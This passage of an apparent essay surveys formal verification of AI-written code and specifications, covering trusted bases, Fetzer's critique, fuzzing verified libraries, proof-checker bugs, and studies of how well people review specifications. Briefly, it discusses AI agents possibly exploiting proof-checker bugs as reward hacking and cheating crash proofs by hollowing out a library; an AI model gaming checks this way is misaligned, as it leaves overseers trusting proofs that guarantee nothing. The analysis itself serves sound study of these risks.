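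The results also show that mutation can be unreliable on its own. DafnyCert found no certificate for 324 methods, so for those it had to rely on the share of altered programs that the verifier rejected. That share was 100% for 21 specifications that later turned out to be weak, and below 100% for 61 of the 72 that later turned out to be strong.

### Strong specifications of the wrong thing

Silva and colleagues state that DafnyCert doesn't check whether a specification matches what the user wanted. "The result is in the list, and no element is smaller than it" is a strong specification, but it describes the smallest number, so it is wrong if the user wanted the largest. A weak specification can also be right. If a user wants the position of the largest number in the list 4, 9, 9, either position of 9 will do, and a specification that allowed only one of them would reject good programs. DafnyCert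 also assumes that a method always gives the same result for the same input, so it doesn't apply to programs that make random choices.

An AI system can easily produce a strong but wrong specification if it works from faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that when an incorrect program verifies, the specification may be too weak or may repeat the program's mistake. For example, a model might read the old version of the largest-number function and specify that the result is the largest number in the list or 0, whichever is greater. This specification allows exactly one result for every list, so DafnyCert would certify it as strong, and MutDafny would find that most changes to the code break the proof. But the old version satisfies the specification, while the corrected version doesn't.

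Trying wrong answers on this specification would expose the mistake only if somebody tried a list of negative numbers, the case the programmer overlooked. A better precaution is to have the model write the specification from the user's request without seeing the code. Withholding the code may not make the specification much worse. When Ye and colleagues gave models the correct code as well as the description, the models' specifications improved only slightly or got worse, though those models date from 2025.

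### Why proofs still need tests

A team that uses formal verification still has to test, because sample answers are the most direct way to compare a specification with what people want. Testing also requires someone to know which answers are right. Xie and colleagues had solutions that two websites had already accepted, and Agarwal and colleagues had years of contestants' attempts to break one another's programs. A team writing something new may have only a few examples and its own understanding of the task.

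However, testing a specification can accomplish more than testing code. Somebody has to think of a list with only negative numbers to find the bug in the old largest-number function by running it. An ordinary list such as 5, 3, 7 is enough to show that the postcondition "no element exceeds the result" is too weak, because it accepts 8 as the answer. Once the author also requires the result to be in the list, Dafny rejects the old function, even if nobody has thought of negative numbers, because the proof must cover every list.

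This works only if the missing requirement shows up as a wrong answer. A proof that Jitskit's key-value store returns the last value saved under each key would have ruled out the trick of recomputing the benchmark's values, because the proof would have to hold for every value. But a program that kept its data only in temporary memory could satisfy the same specification, answering every request correctly until the computer restarted and the data was lost. Testing with wrong sample answers would reveal no weakness in the postcondition, and a check like DafnyCert's would find that the postcondition allows only one answer to each request. Somebody would have to think of restarts, and either add them to the specification or restart the finished program and check what data remains.

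## What a proof still asks people to trust

A proof is about a mathematical description of a program, while users run a compiled file on a physical machine, together with other code. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong result even though the proof is valid and the specification adequate. The trusted base, meaning everything the guarantee depends on, has several parts even for the verified largest-number function:

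| Part of the trusted base | How the verified function could still fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | The author specified the smallest number, and the user wanted the largest |
| Model of the language or machine | The proof assumes unlimited memory, and the program crashes on a very long list |
| Verifier | A fault in Dafny or its solver lets a false step through |
| Compiler | It translates the comparison `>` incorrectly |
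| Runtime, the support code that every program in the language uses | It fetches the wrong element for `numbers[i]` |
| Unverified code around the proven part | The code that reads the list from a file drops the minus signs |

The last row also includes anyone who calls the function. Dafny makes sure that other Dafny code never passes it an empty list. If a company compiles the function to Java and calls it from ordinary Java code, nothing enforces that precondition, and the proof doesn't cover what happens when the list is empty.

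In real projects, the model of the language can be large. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to help prove that a Rust version of a C program behaves like the original. Its trusted base includes Rocq's proof checker, a parser, a mathematical description of the compiler's internal language, and models of 103 library functions and built-in operations. An error in the model of a single memory-allocation function could make a proof about any program that uses it wrong. The Ethereum Foundation's list of what must be trusted in one of its own projects also includes the tools that convert code into Lean and, if anyone runs the result, Lean's runtime.

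Mistakes are especially likely when an AI system writes the model by reading the code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that such a model is only the AI system's interpretation of the program. Their example is ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of computers. The computers elect a leader by voting, and in the real code a computer's new vote overwrites its previous one. An AI-written model kept the old votes as well, so any proof about that model would have been about a different voting process from the one ZooKeeper uses. In the benchmark this example comes from, AI-written models scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a fixed translation program to an AI system, because someone who finds a mistake in one of its rules can correct every translation that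 used the rule.

### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

However good the model is, it is still a model. The philosopher James Fetzer built an argument on this in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, and started a long dispute among computer scientists. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, so the conclusion is only as certain as the premises.
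2. An abstract machine exists only as a set of definitions. An instruction on it does whatever its definition states, so a proof can settle how a program behaves there.
3. On a physical machine, the claim that an instruction has a certain effect is a claim about electronics. People have to find out by observation whether it is true, and it may be false.
4. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what will happen when a physical machine runs a program.

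Fetzer concluded that verification could never be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

Hardware sometimes behaves differently from its description. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data in one row of some memory chips by repeatedly reading a neighboring row. A proof of the largest-number function assumes that the numbers in the list stay the same while the loop runs, but on such a chip they might change.

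Ten computer scientists wrote a letter calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". A calmer and more common reply was that nobody who understood verification had promised what he said was impossible. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer's calculations describe a model of a bridge rather than the bridge itself, but few people think engineers should therefore build without them.

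Britain's Ministry of Defence developed a microprocessor called Viper for uses where failure could kill, and publicity for it emphasized that mathematicians had proved its design correct. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, wrote in 1989 that nobody can prove a physical device correct, only a description of it, and that the proofs covered only some of the steps from the specification to the circuit. A company that had licensed the design later sued the ministry over the claims but went out of business before a court could decide the case.

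Researchers can also answer Fetzer by extending proofs to the layers beneath the source code. In 1989 William Bevier and colleagues published linked proofs for a small compiler, an assembler and a microprocessor design, in which each layer's proof established an assumption that the layer above needed. The lowest proof still covered only a description of a circuit, so the work didn't refute Fetzer, but it left far less to take on trust than a proof about source code alone.

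Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but it is a poor reason to prefer code without a proof, which runs on the same hardware. It is a better reason to keep testing, because a test runs the compiler's output, the runtime and the physical machine together. It can expose faults in any of these, and in parts of the trusted base that nobody listed.

### Testing software that people had verified

Two studies tested verified software in this way before AI systems could write proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared what the compiled programs did. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers, and every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

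Yang and colleagues found errors in early versions of CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, but these were in the front end, which first reads the C program and had no proof at the time. They found none in its middle stages, which rearrange the program to make it faster, though every other compiler had errors there. After the developers fixed the front end, tests using about six years of processor time found no more cases of wrong code.

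One problem did involve the verified part of CompCert. For a program that needed a lot of temporary memory, the compiler produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768. The proof's model of the processor left out this limit, so the proof was valid for a slightly different processor from the real one. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the mistake never reached a running program.

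The second study looked at systems that run on several computers at once. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

- Eleven were in unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk or the user. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that no message arrives twice, but the network code could deliver duplicates.
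- Three were in specifications. One was the gap in IronFleet's specification described earlier, about repeated requests.
- Two were in the tools around the verifier. In one case, if the solver crashed, IronFleet's tool could report that the proof had succeeded.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered, the rules by which the computers agree on a result. Those rules are notoriously easy to get wrong, so the proofs had removed a serious source of failure. But a bug outside the proofs can still crash a customer's server, and a programmer who hears that a system is verified may test the network code less carefully than usual, even though most of the bugs were there.

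### A verified compression library built by AI agents

A 2026 experiment applied the same approach to lean-zip, the verified version of zlib from the table in the first section. Lean-zip's main theorem, that decompression restores the original data, covers anything smaller than a gigabyte. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten AI agents built and proved the library autonomously. The agents didn't write the Lean runtime the library depends on.

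The tester used fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and other misbehavior. He first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code was proved and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on attacks that had worked against the ordinary zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere.

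The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime. When a program needs space for *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* is close to the largest number that the machine can represent, the sum exceeds that limit and wraps around to a very small number. The runtime then sets aside only about 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that, which is called a buffer overflow. Attackers can sometimes use one to take control of a program. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that time, so it could affect any Lean program that let a stranger choose *n*.

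The other bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, for which the agents had proved nothing. Each archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) could crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program makes the comparison first. The same check in lean-zip would also have stopped the malicious archive that triggered the runtime bug, which relied on an impossible size.

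Lean itself, rather than the proof, accounts for much of the clean result in the verified code. Ordinary Lean code can't write outside an array even if nobody has proved anything about what it computes, and the unverified archive code had no memory faults of its own either. The fuzzers were also looking mainly for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem rules out a file coming back from compression altered. A hundred million runs without a crash are only weak evidence that files come back unchanged.

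A proof in Lean can also be about different code from the code that runs. To make a program faster, a Lean programmer can tell the compiler to replace a proved function with another version, and Lean doesn't check that the two agree. So anyone who relies on a proved Lean program has to look for such replacements as well as for gaps in the proof.

### Faults in the proof checker

A fault in the proof checker could be worse than one in the runtime, because the checker could accept a proof of something false. Sozeau and colleagues (2020) report in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found about one critical bug of this kind a year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

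These bugs seem to have done little harm, probably because exploiting one usually takes a strange construction that nobody would write while honestly trying to prove something true. AI agents may change this, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts and counts anything the checker accepts as a success is much more likely to hit on such a construction. Exploiting a bug this way would be equivalent to the reward hacking that agents have already done with tests.

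A second checker, written separately, is a good defense against a bug that lets an invalid proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This matters most when nobody can read the proof. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found in November 2026 with the help of Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean announced its full confidence in the proof after running the checker.

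Running a second checker takes much less work than finding the proof. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean (2024), a checker for Lean written in Lean, took only 20% to 50% longer than the official one and could check Lean's entire library of mathematics. But a second checker reads the same definitions and theorem statements as the first, so adding more checkers would not have caught the 1,091 CompCert theorems that had turned into `True`. The checkers would also share any mistake in the rules of Lean's logic, and they give no more reason to trust the compiler, the runtime or the machine.

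### Proving the compiled file

Most proofs about programs concern the source code, which makes them shorter but means people still have to trust the compiler. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), for example, AI agents wrote proofs for 22 pieces of C code in a widely used compression library. Whether C code is safe depends on what C means, and the proofs use CompCert's mathematical description of the language. Someone who compiles the library with another compiler has to trust that compiler to follow the same description.

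The compiler can matter even where the source code looks harmless. The same project found that liblzma sometimes adds zero to a null pointer, a memory address that points to nothing. On most machines the result would be the same null pointer. But the C standard doesn't define the operation, so a compiler may assume it never happens and rearrange the surrounding code accordingly.

People can remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving it correct, as CompCert's developers did, or by verifying the compiled file itself, instruction by instruction. With the second approach, it doesn't matter whether the compiler had a bug or had even been tampered with, because the proof is about whatever the compiler produced. People also no longer have to trust the description of the programming language. If the file contains the runtime and the libraries the program uses, the proof must cover them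 too. For instance, an attempt to prove that lean-zip's entire compiled file is memory-safe would have failed at the faulty addition in the Lean runtime.

In exchange, people have to trust a description of the processor's instructions and of the operating system. Each instruction does something fairly simple, and many programs can share one description, so people can check it much more thoroughly than a model of a single program. The proofs become enormous, however, because a single line of source code can turn into many instructions, and names, types and loops are no longer visible. Recompiling the program with different settings also produces a different file, which needs a new proof. These problems made the method impractical for most software when people had to write the proofs. Two projects in late 2026 used AI agents to write them on a large scale.

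### Signal's encryption library

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents for verifying programs, and used it on libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes two large parts of the proof: about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the instructions in the compiled file behave as specified. The work took four weeks.

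The proofs cover two stages of a conversation. In the first, two people establish a shared secret even if one is offline. In the second, their phones keep changing the keys, so someone who steals one key can't read everything sent before it and loses access to later messages once the intrusion ends. Libnanews reports that the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. The result also depends on the basic encryption operations meeting their contracts, which the researchers assumed instead of proving.

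A mistake in those 26,000 lines could invalidate the guarantee, and AI agents helped write them. The agents wrote the first definitions of the processor's instructions and of how Linux runs a program. An incorrect definition would be the same kind of error as CompCert's missing 16-bit limit, and Lean could not detect it. People did examine the most important parts. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), experts reviewed every specification of Signal's security goals, and agents then audited the proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for a person to look at again. The agents therefore partly decided where people should look. If the 1% refers to all the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines.

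The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the library. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is mutation testing applied to a security specification, and it is good evidence that the specification isn't vacuous. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of flaws, because both bugs were already known.

The proof doesn't cover the whole Signal app. Tom's Hardware points out that someone could add code to the app that copies each message before encryption, and read everything without invalidating any theorem. The researchers verified a build for Linux on an Arm processor, with a small amount of code added around the library, but people mostly use Signal on Android phones and iPhones. Applying the result to the file on a particular phone therefore requires some trust in a compiler again. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally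 verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that Google hasn't disclosed the cost and that Signal's earlier verification work made the project faster, so four weeks may be a poor guide to how long other software would take.

### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, covered far more software in October 2026 by proving much less about it. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that passes generated data to the library so that a fuzzer can look for crashes. The two companies turned these harnesses into theorems. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique from the National University of Singapore, set out the procedure:

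1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single file of RISC-V instructions. It also adds checks that make the program crash whenever it uses memory wrongly.
2. A tool generates the theorem, which is that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, whatever the modeled operating system does.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it corrects the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the corrected version, and the agent proves that instead.

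In the fourth step, an agent could cheat by changing the library so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the companies penalized changes to the library, rewarded agents for proving which inputs a change affects, and kept a record of every change for auditing.

The agents proved the theorem for 239 entry points, or harnesses, in 123 libraries. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives the total as about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer trying random files would be unlikely to reach it.

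People still need to trust the harnesses, the theorem statements, the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer it runs on, though nobody needs to read the 180 million lines. The companies limited the work to programs that do one thing at a time and carry all their libraries in the same file. Most phones and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so most users must still trust a compiler. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, unless the harness checks for them. Some harnesses do, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and crashing if the result has changed.

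Lim and colleagues object mainly to the harnesses, which were written to make fuzzing efficient and often make the same few library calls in the same order every time. The researchers constructed a small example with three functions, which open a stream of data, read part of it and close it. The harness calls each function once, in that order, and a proof that this never crashes would be valid. But the reading function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, the function copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. Any ordinary program that reads in pieces could trigger this, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the harness never reads twice.

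To see how much the real harnesses leave out, the researchers counted the functions that 29 of the libraries with public proofs offer to other programs. On average, a library's harness mentioned only 22.1% of them. The figure was 58.0% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, a library that reads a common data format. These percentages don't measure how much of the code the proofs cover, because one function may call many others internally. But a function that the harness never reaches, directly or indirectly, has no proof, and a "verified" label on the library would mislead someone who relies on that function.

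Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which treat the input as a list of instructions and call the library's functions in any order that its documentation allows. The new harnesses mention 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them has already exposed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved that the libraries never crash under them, which would be much harder. A proof for the original harness in the example can follow one short sequence of calls, but a proof for the new one has to cover sequences of any length. The agent would need to find an invariant, for example that the reading position never passes the end of the data, and show that every function preserves it. The proof would also depend on a new assumption, that the agents and their reviewers have correctly worked out which orders of calls the library allows.

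## Whether specifications are easier to review than code

A person has to read and judge a broader harness, just like any other part of a specification. Formal verification saves reviewers work only if the specification is easier to review than the code. "Easier" could mean that specifications are shorter than code, that people understand them faster, or that reviewers miss fewer errors in them. One of these can be true without the others. A short formula may take an hour to understand, and a formula that everyone understands immediately may still leave something out.

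### How long specifications are

The Dafny specification of the largest-number function takes three lines, and the code without its invariants takes nine. But a Python programmer could write the function as `max(numbers)`, which is shorter than any specification of it. How much shorter a specification is than the code depends on how many steps the code needs that a description of the result can leave out.

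The saving also varies among large systems. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4 in 2009, wrote about 4,900 lines of specification for 8,700 lines of C. For IronFleet, presented in 2015, Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues wrote about 1,400 lines of specification for 5,100 lines of code. Someone who read the specification instead of the code would read a little over half as much for seL4 and about a quarter as much for IronFleet. The proofs were far longer, at about 200,000 lines for seL4 and 39,000 for IronFleet, but a verifier checks those.

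Comparing the length of a specification with that of its proof overstates how much reading the specification saves. The proof about Signal's library is about 250 times as long as the part that people have to trust, but the alternative was to read the library's code, not the proof.

Small programs can need long annotations. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) collected 110 Dafny programs for *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*. The programs had 2,505 lines of code and 1,211 lines of annotations, which include the specifications and the hints for the verifier. Programs that check whether something satisfies a condition had 88 lines of annotations for 507 lines of code, whereas mathematical programs had 316 for 240. A reviewer can skip the hints, but first has to identify them.

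### When a specification is itself code

Some programmers doubt that a specification can be both complete and much shorter than the code. The blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) argues this using Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published a document and suggested that an agent could use it to rebuild Symphony in any programming language. The document is a sixth as long as the program, but much of it consists of database fields, formulas and pseudocode. One formula makes the program wait ten seconds before retrying a failed task and double the wait after each further failure, up to five minutes.

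In the blog's test, Claude Code built Symphony in Haskell from this document, and the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a task as simple as creating an empty repository. A more precise document might have prevented this, but it would have been longer and even more like code.

Symphony's document is in prose, and no verifier checks programs against it. A formal specification can be shorter because it only has to distinguish right results from wrong ones, not describe how to produce them. For example, the same few lines specify every sorting algorithm, however complicated. How well this answers the objection depends on what people want the specification to guarantee.

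A specification is easiest to review when the new software is a faster version of a program that people already use. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite Lean functions to run faster and prove that each new function returns the same result as the old one on every input. The specification is itself code, the old function, but nobody has to write it, and the reviewer reads a one-line theorem. The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 of the 189 functions they were given. One function found the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination, and an agent replaced it with one that stores and reuses partial results.

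Few real programs are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues also had agents translate 17 applications into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents then proved 92 faster functions equal to the ones they replaced, and these functions sped up 47 of 51 typical uses of the applications. Only tests checked that the Lean versions behaved like the original programs, so the proofs don't show that the optimized applications do.

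Equality can also be the wrong requirement. An agent that optimized the old largest-number function would have to preserve its bug. Equality can also be too strict, such as when callers need only an approximate decimal result. The proofs don't cover effects that Lean doesn't define, such as reading a file.

For a new program, people could write the simplest correct version, review that, and let an agent replace it with a fast one. The simple version would be the specification, and although it would still be code, it would be written to be easy to read. This is probably the best answer to the objection where it applies, since much of the difficulty in real code comes from making it fast.

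A round trip is also easy to specify. The lean-zip library is large, but the theorem that decompressing compressed data restores the original fits on one line. The theorem is short partly because it requires little. A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything. Requiring files that other programs can open would mean specifying the compression format, which takes much longer.

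Safety properties, which forbid some bad event, can stay short as a program grows. Anthropic and Theorem used essentially the same statement, that the program never crashes, for 123 libraries, although each harness needed its own review. A bank could require that no transfer changes the total amount of money in its accounts. That requirement would stay the same for one kind of transfer or fifty, but a program that refused every transfer would also satisfy it.

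The objection is much stronger when people want to specify everything a program does. Symphony's retry delay could have been five seconds or twenty, and no general principle determines it, so a full specification has to contain the number just as the code does. Tax software has thousands of such rules. Reviewers would also have to keep rereading the specification, because many changes to ordinary software change what it is supposed to do. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the examples of adding a side effect or changing the form of an output.

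User interfaces are harder still. A designer could specify that no two buttons overlap and that people can reach every button from the keyboard, and a verifier could check both. But a formal description of exactly how a screen looks would be about as long as the code that draws it, and a reviewer could more easily tell whether the screen is confusing by looking at it than by reading the description.

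### How well people understand specifications

One experiment compared a specification directly with its code (Snook and Harrison, 2004, *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation*). *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (Snook, 2001) describes it in detail. The specification described vehicles moving along roads and across junctions, and was written in Z, a notation that combines set theory and logic and divides a specification into blocks called schemas. The code was a Java program with the same structure, and neither had comments.

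The 36 participants were second-year computing students who had been taught similar amounts of Java and formal methods. Half, chosen at random, read the Z text, and the rest read the Java. They had to describe what the whole text represented and then what one named part of it did. A marker who didn't know which text each student had read scored the answers out of 22.

The Java readers averaged about 8.9 points and the Z readers about 8.3. Snook concluded that formal specifications are no more difficult to understand than code. Z could still be harder to understand, since the 95% confidence bound allows for a Z average up to 25% below the Java average. The results also provide no evidence that Z was easier, and both groups missed more than half of the points.

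The experiment tested notation more than specification. The main reason to expect specifications to be easier to review is that they leave out how the program works, but the Z text had the same structure as the program, so its readers got little of that benefit. A reader might find the two postconditions of a sorting function much easier to review than 50 lines of sorting code.

The Z text also contained three errors that nobody had noticed before the experiment. Two were minor, but the third used a schema as if it were a function, and the correction wasn't obvious. None of the 18 readers commented on any of them. Snook assumes they guessed the intended meaning. That helps in a test of understanding, but a reviewer's job is to notice where the text differs from the intended meaning.

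How an author arranges a specification can matter more than its length. Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997), in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, gave 65 students one of three Z versions of the same telephone directory, with 20 questions worth 60 points:

| Version | Total lines | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One schema of 110 lines | 121 | 20.5 |
| Six main schemas of about 20 lines | 159 | 26.7 |
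| 18 smaller schemas | 165 | 27.5 |

The shortest version of the specification was the hardest to understand. Dividing it into six main schemas produced a statistically significant improvement, but dividing it further did not. A team that makes its specification as short as possible could therefore make it harder to review.

In a related experiment, Finney, Rennolls and Fedorec (1998), in *Measuring the comprehensibility of Z specifications*, varied the specifications' names, comments and structure. Across all the students, only meaningful names significantly improved understanding, while among those with top marks only comments did. Neither comments nor the English meanings of names affect what a verifier checks. If someone defined `IsLargest` so that it described the smallest number, Dafny would accept code that returned the smallest number, and a reviewer who trusted the name would approve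 the specification.

### Misreading statements about time

Postconditions describe a single result, but many systems run indefinitely, and their specifications have to describe what happens over time. Engineers often write these specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students got 23% to 24% of the translations into English wrong and 47% of the translations into formulas. The researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods, got 15% and 28% wrong.

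The most common mistake in writing formulas involved a missing "always". In English, the requirement "if a request arrives, a reply eventually follows" covers every request, but a temporal logic formula that states it without "always" covers only a request at the first moment. A server could then ignore all later requests and still satisfy the specification. A reviewer who reads the formula as English will supply the missing word without noticing.

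Judging what a whole set of formulas permits is harder than translating one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of rules for one team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The rules were written in a temporal logic that can also state distances and times. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50%.

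Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better on average, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. The Python programmers mentioned in the first section similarly recognized correct assertions much more often than incorrect ones.

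These experiments support only limited conclusions about Dafny or Lean. Dafny looks much more like ordinary code than Z does, and its verifier would reject malformed text like the Z errors that Snook's readers missed. Most participants were students or members of the public, and a professional who reads Dafny every day would probably do better. But the specifications in the experiments were tiny, while real ones can run to thousands of lines. The error rates may not apply to Dafny or Lean, but the tendency to approve what one reads probably does, since it appeared with both Python and temporal logic, and among experienced people.

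Snook's experiment is the only one of these that compared a specification with the code that implements it, and it took place two decades before AI systems wrote much software. It also measured understanding, so it can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors in a specification than in code.

### Which errors reviewers miss

*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about errors in AI-written specifications. In the study, AI models wrote Lean specifications for about 3,000 LeetCode problems. Each specification expressed its postcondition both as a logical statement and as a short program that accepts or rejects an answer. AI agents later tried to prove that the two forms always agree.

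One of the researchers read 300 of these specifications and compared them with the problem descriptions, without help from an AI model. The specifications had already passed tests and review by AI models, so the most obvious errors were presumably gone. The review and the proof attempts together exposed errors in 14 of them:

- The reviewer alone found nine. In these cases the agents had proved that the two forms agreed, but both were wrong in the same way.
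- The reviewer and the proof attempts both found three.
- The proof attempts alone found two, which the reviewer had read and passed.

The reviewer therefore caught 12 of the 14 known errors, but there may be others that neither method found. The five errors that the proof attempts exposed are a fairer test, because the agents found them independently. The reviewer caught three of those, but five errors are far too few to give a reliable rate.

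One of the two errors the reviewer missed was in a formula written without brackets. The first line below adds brackets to show the intended meaning, and the second adds them to show how Lean parsed the formula.

```
∀ i, i < n → (A ↔ B)
∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every", `→` means "implies", and `↔` means that two statements are either both true or both false. Suppose a program receives *n* numbers and must mark the negative ones. `A` could be "mark `i` is set" and `B` could be "number `i` is negative". The author meant that, at every position below *n*, the mark is set exactly when the number is negative.

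Suppose the list has three numbers and `i` is 5. In Lean's interpretation, the part in brackets is "if 5 is less than 3, then mark 5 is set", which is automatically true because 5 isn't less than 3. `B` would then have to be true too, so number 5 would have to be negative, but the list has no number at that position. The formula is therefore false whatever the program returns, so the specification rejects even the right answer. A person who reads the unbracketed formula aloud will probably understand it as intended.

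This error could not have let wrong code through, because no program could satisfy the specification, so any attempt to prove a program correct would have failed. A misplaced bracket that weakened the specification would be more dangerous, because the proof might then succeed and nobody would have a reason to look at the formula again.

The same researcher also read AI-written programs for the 300 problems and found errors in some. But the study didn't compare how long the two kinds of reading took or what share of the errors each missed, so it doesn't show whether the specifications were easier to review.

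### Why omissions are hard to see

A sufficiently careful reader can find a wrong bracket by checking one line at a time, but can't find an omission that way, because the lines that are present may all be correct. The specification "no element exceeds the result" is true of a correct largest-number function, but it also allows a result of 100 for the list 3, 9, 4. To see that something is missing, the reviewer has to think of such a result. The participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to do the same when they looked for a losing plan, and they usually failed.

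Omissions are hard to find in code too, as the Django patch that didn't update `urlize` showed. But code does something on every input, so a person who runs it may notice that behavior is missing. A specification that leaves out a requirement doesn't reveal the omission by crashing or printing a strange result.

Reviewers do much better when they have a separate list of requirements to compare the specification against. Wang and colleagues had two experts examine 100 specifications written by their trained models that had passed every automatic check. The experts found ten errors, each a missing restriction on the input, such as a limit on the size of a number or the required format for a time. LeetCode's problem descriptions state these restrictions, so the experts could check them one by one. Both experts read the same 20 of the specifications, and they agreed on every one.

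Those ten omissions would have been fairly harmless in practice. A precondition that permits too many inputs makes the proof harder, because the program has to be right on inputs it will never receive. A missing postcondition, however, can let wrong code through. New software also rarely comes with a description as complete as LeetCode's. Jitskit's developers had never written down that a database must store its data, so a reviewer who compared the specification with their written requirements would have found nothing missing.

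### What helps reviewers

Examples of what a specification accepts and rejects can reveal what it omits. In the programs that Faria and colleagues collected, Dafny checks the expected results of tests against the specification without running the code. One program searches a sorted list for a number and returns its position, or −1 if the number is absent. Suppose its postcondition required only that any returned position inside the list contain the number. A search of the list 1, 4, 4, 6 for 3 should return −1, but this postcondition would also allow 50, because it doesn't restrict positions outside the list. Dafny couldn't prove that the result is −1, so the test would fail and expose the omission.

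Examples can also show where a specification is deliberately loose. A search for 4 in the same list may return either position of 4, and a test that accepted only the first would be stricter than the author intended. A reviewer may find it easier to approve "1 or 2 is acceptable, 0 is not" than the formula that expresses the rule.

Asking people to invent their own examples seems to help much less. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, repeated the capture-the-flag experiment with 55 people and a simpler choice between valid and invalid. Some participants had to draw three winning routes before calling a set of rules valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. They were right 66% of the time, or 67% if the software told them whether their routes obeyed the rules. People who drew no routes were right 62% of the time, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

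Three winning routes are weak evidence that no losing route exists, and a person who hasn't thought of the losing route can't draw it. A tool may be able to find such a counterexample for them, as Post2Exe does for postconditions. The reviewer then only has to decide whether one particular answer is wrong, which is much easier. Hurley and colleagues didn't test examples chosen by a tool, so their result doesn't count against this method.

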